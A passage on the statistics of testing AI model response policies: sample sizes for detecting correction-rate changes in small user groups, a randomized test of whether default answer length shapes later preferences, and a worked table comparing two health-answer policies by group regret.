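Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two correction rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when the policies don't differ, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). With rates of 0.10 and 0.12, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 new users per arm. These users have to be different people, because ten corrections from one person are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

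To detect the same rise within a group that makes up 5% of users, the company still needs about 3,800 members of that group per arm. To get them from new users as they arrive, it has to enrol about 77,000 users per arm.

A change in a small group is much harder to detect from the overall rate alone. If corrections rise from 10% to 12% among one in twenty users and don't change for anyone else, the overall rate rises from 10% to 10.1%. Detecting that would take about 1.4 million users per arm, so even a careful test can find no overall effect and miss a real change in the group.

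The trial needs fewer users if the company can recognise the group on arrival, for instance by a language setting, and enrol only its members. But it can't recognise therapists who haven't said what they do. A small company may do better to recruit therapists directly and have them try both policies, though they will know they are in a study and may be unusually patient.

### A proposed test for anchoring

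An ordinary live test can't show whether people like a default or have got used to it. The design proposed below is meant to separate the two.

The company randomly gives half its new users short answers by default and the other half long ones. Anyone can still ask for something different. After two months, it shows everyone the same new question with a short answer and a long one side by side, in random order and with neither preselected. Each person clicks once to pick the style they want from then on, and can change it later. The company compares how many people in each group picked long answers.

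Because the assignment was random, the two arms should start with the same mix of tastes. If 50% of each arm picks long answers, the first default had no lasting effect on the average choice, even if few people had changed it before, since inertia alone could explain why they kept it. If 60% of those who started with long answers pick them, compared with 40% of those who started with short ones, the first default has probably shaped what people choose. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 50% against 55%, would take about 1,600 choices per arm.

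People who leave can create a false gap between the arms. Suppose each arm starts with 1,000 people, half of whom prefer long answers, and 100 of those who prefer long answers leave the short arm. Only 400 of the remaining 900, or 44%, will pick long answers, even though no one's taste has changed. The company should send the same choice to people who have left, and report how large the gap would be under different assumptions about those who don't reply.

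A gap between the arms could also reflect unfamiliarity, since people in the short arm have hardly seen a long answer. To test this, the company could give everyone two weeks of each style in random order and then offer the choice again. If the gap closes, that would suggest unfamiliarity had caused it, while a lasting gap would be better evidence that the default had shaped people's tastes. The assistant should not store the assigned style as a preference during the experiment, because it would then keep giving the arms different answers after the choice.

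### Two policies that rank differently

Suppose a company scores two policies for health questions out of 5 (the scores here are invented). Policy A gives the answer that suits the average user. Policy B asks the user one question first, and its scores include a 0.2 deduction for the effort of answering. The oracle scores 4.5 for every group.

| Group | Share of users | Policy A | Policy B | Regret, A | Regret, B |
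|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who read the language easily | 80% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Clinicians | 15% | 3.4 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Patients who are still learning the language | 5% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Average | | 4.155 | 4.075 | 0.345 | 0.425 |

Policy A's average score is 0.08 points higher than Policy B's. Four users in five score 0.3 points lower under B, and their combined loss slightly outweighs the larger gains of the rest. But language learners, the worst-off group, score 1.1 points higher under B.

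Small changes in the assumptions would erase A's lead. If the deduction for the trouble of answering a question were 0.1 instead of 0.2, B would average 4.175 and beat A on both measures. B would also have the higher average if language learners made up more than about 11% of users, with clinicians still at 15%. A company that tested only people who read the language easily would miss this.

The company can also be more confident about the difference for language learners than about the difference in overall averages. Suppose it tests each policy on 400 people, and individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference in overall averages is then about 0.07, so A's lead of 0.08 could easily be luck. Each test includes only about 20 language learners, so the standard error for them is about 0.32, but B's lead of 1.1 is more than three times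 as large. If the company had decided beforehand to choose the policy with the best overall average among those that score at least 3 out of 5 in every group, it would choose B.
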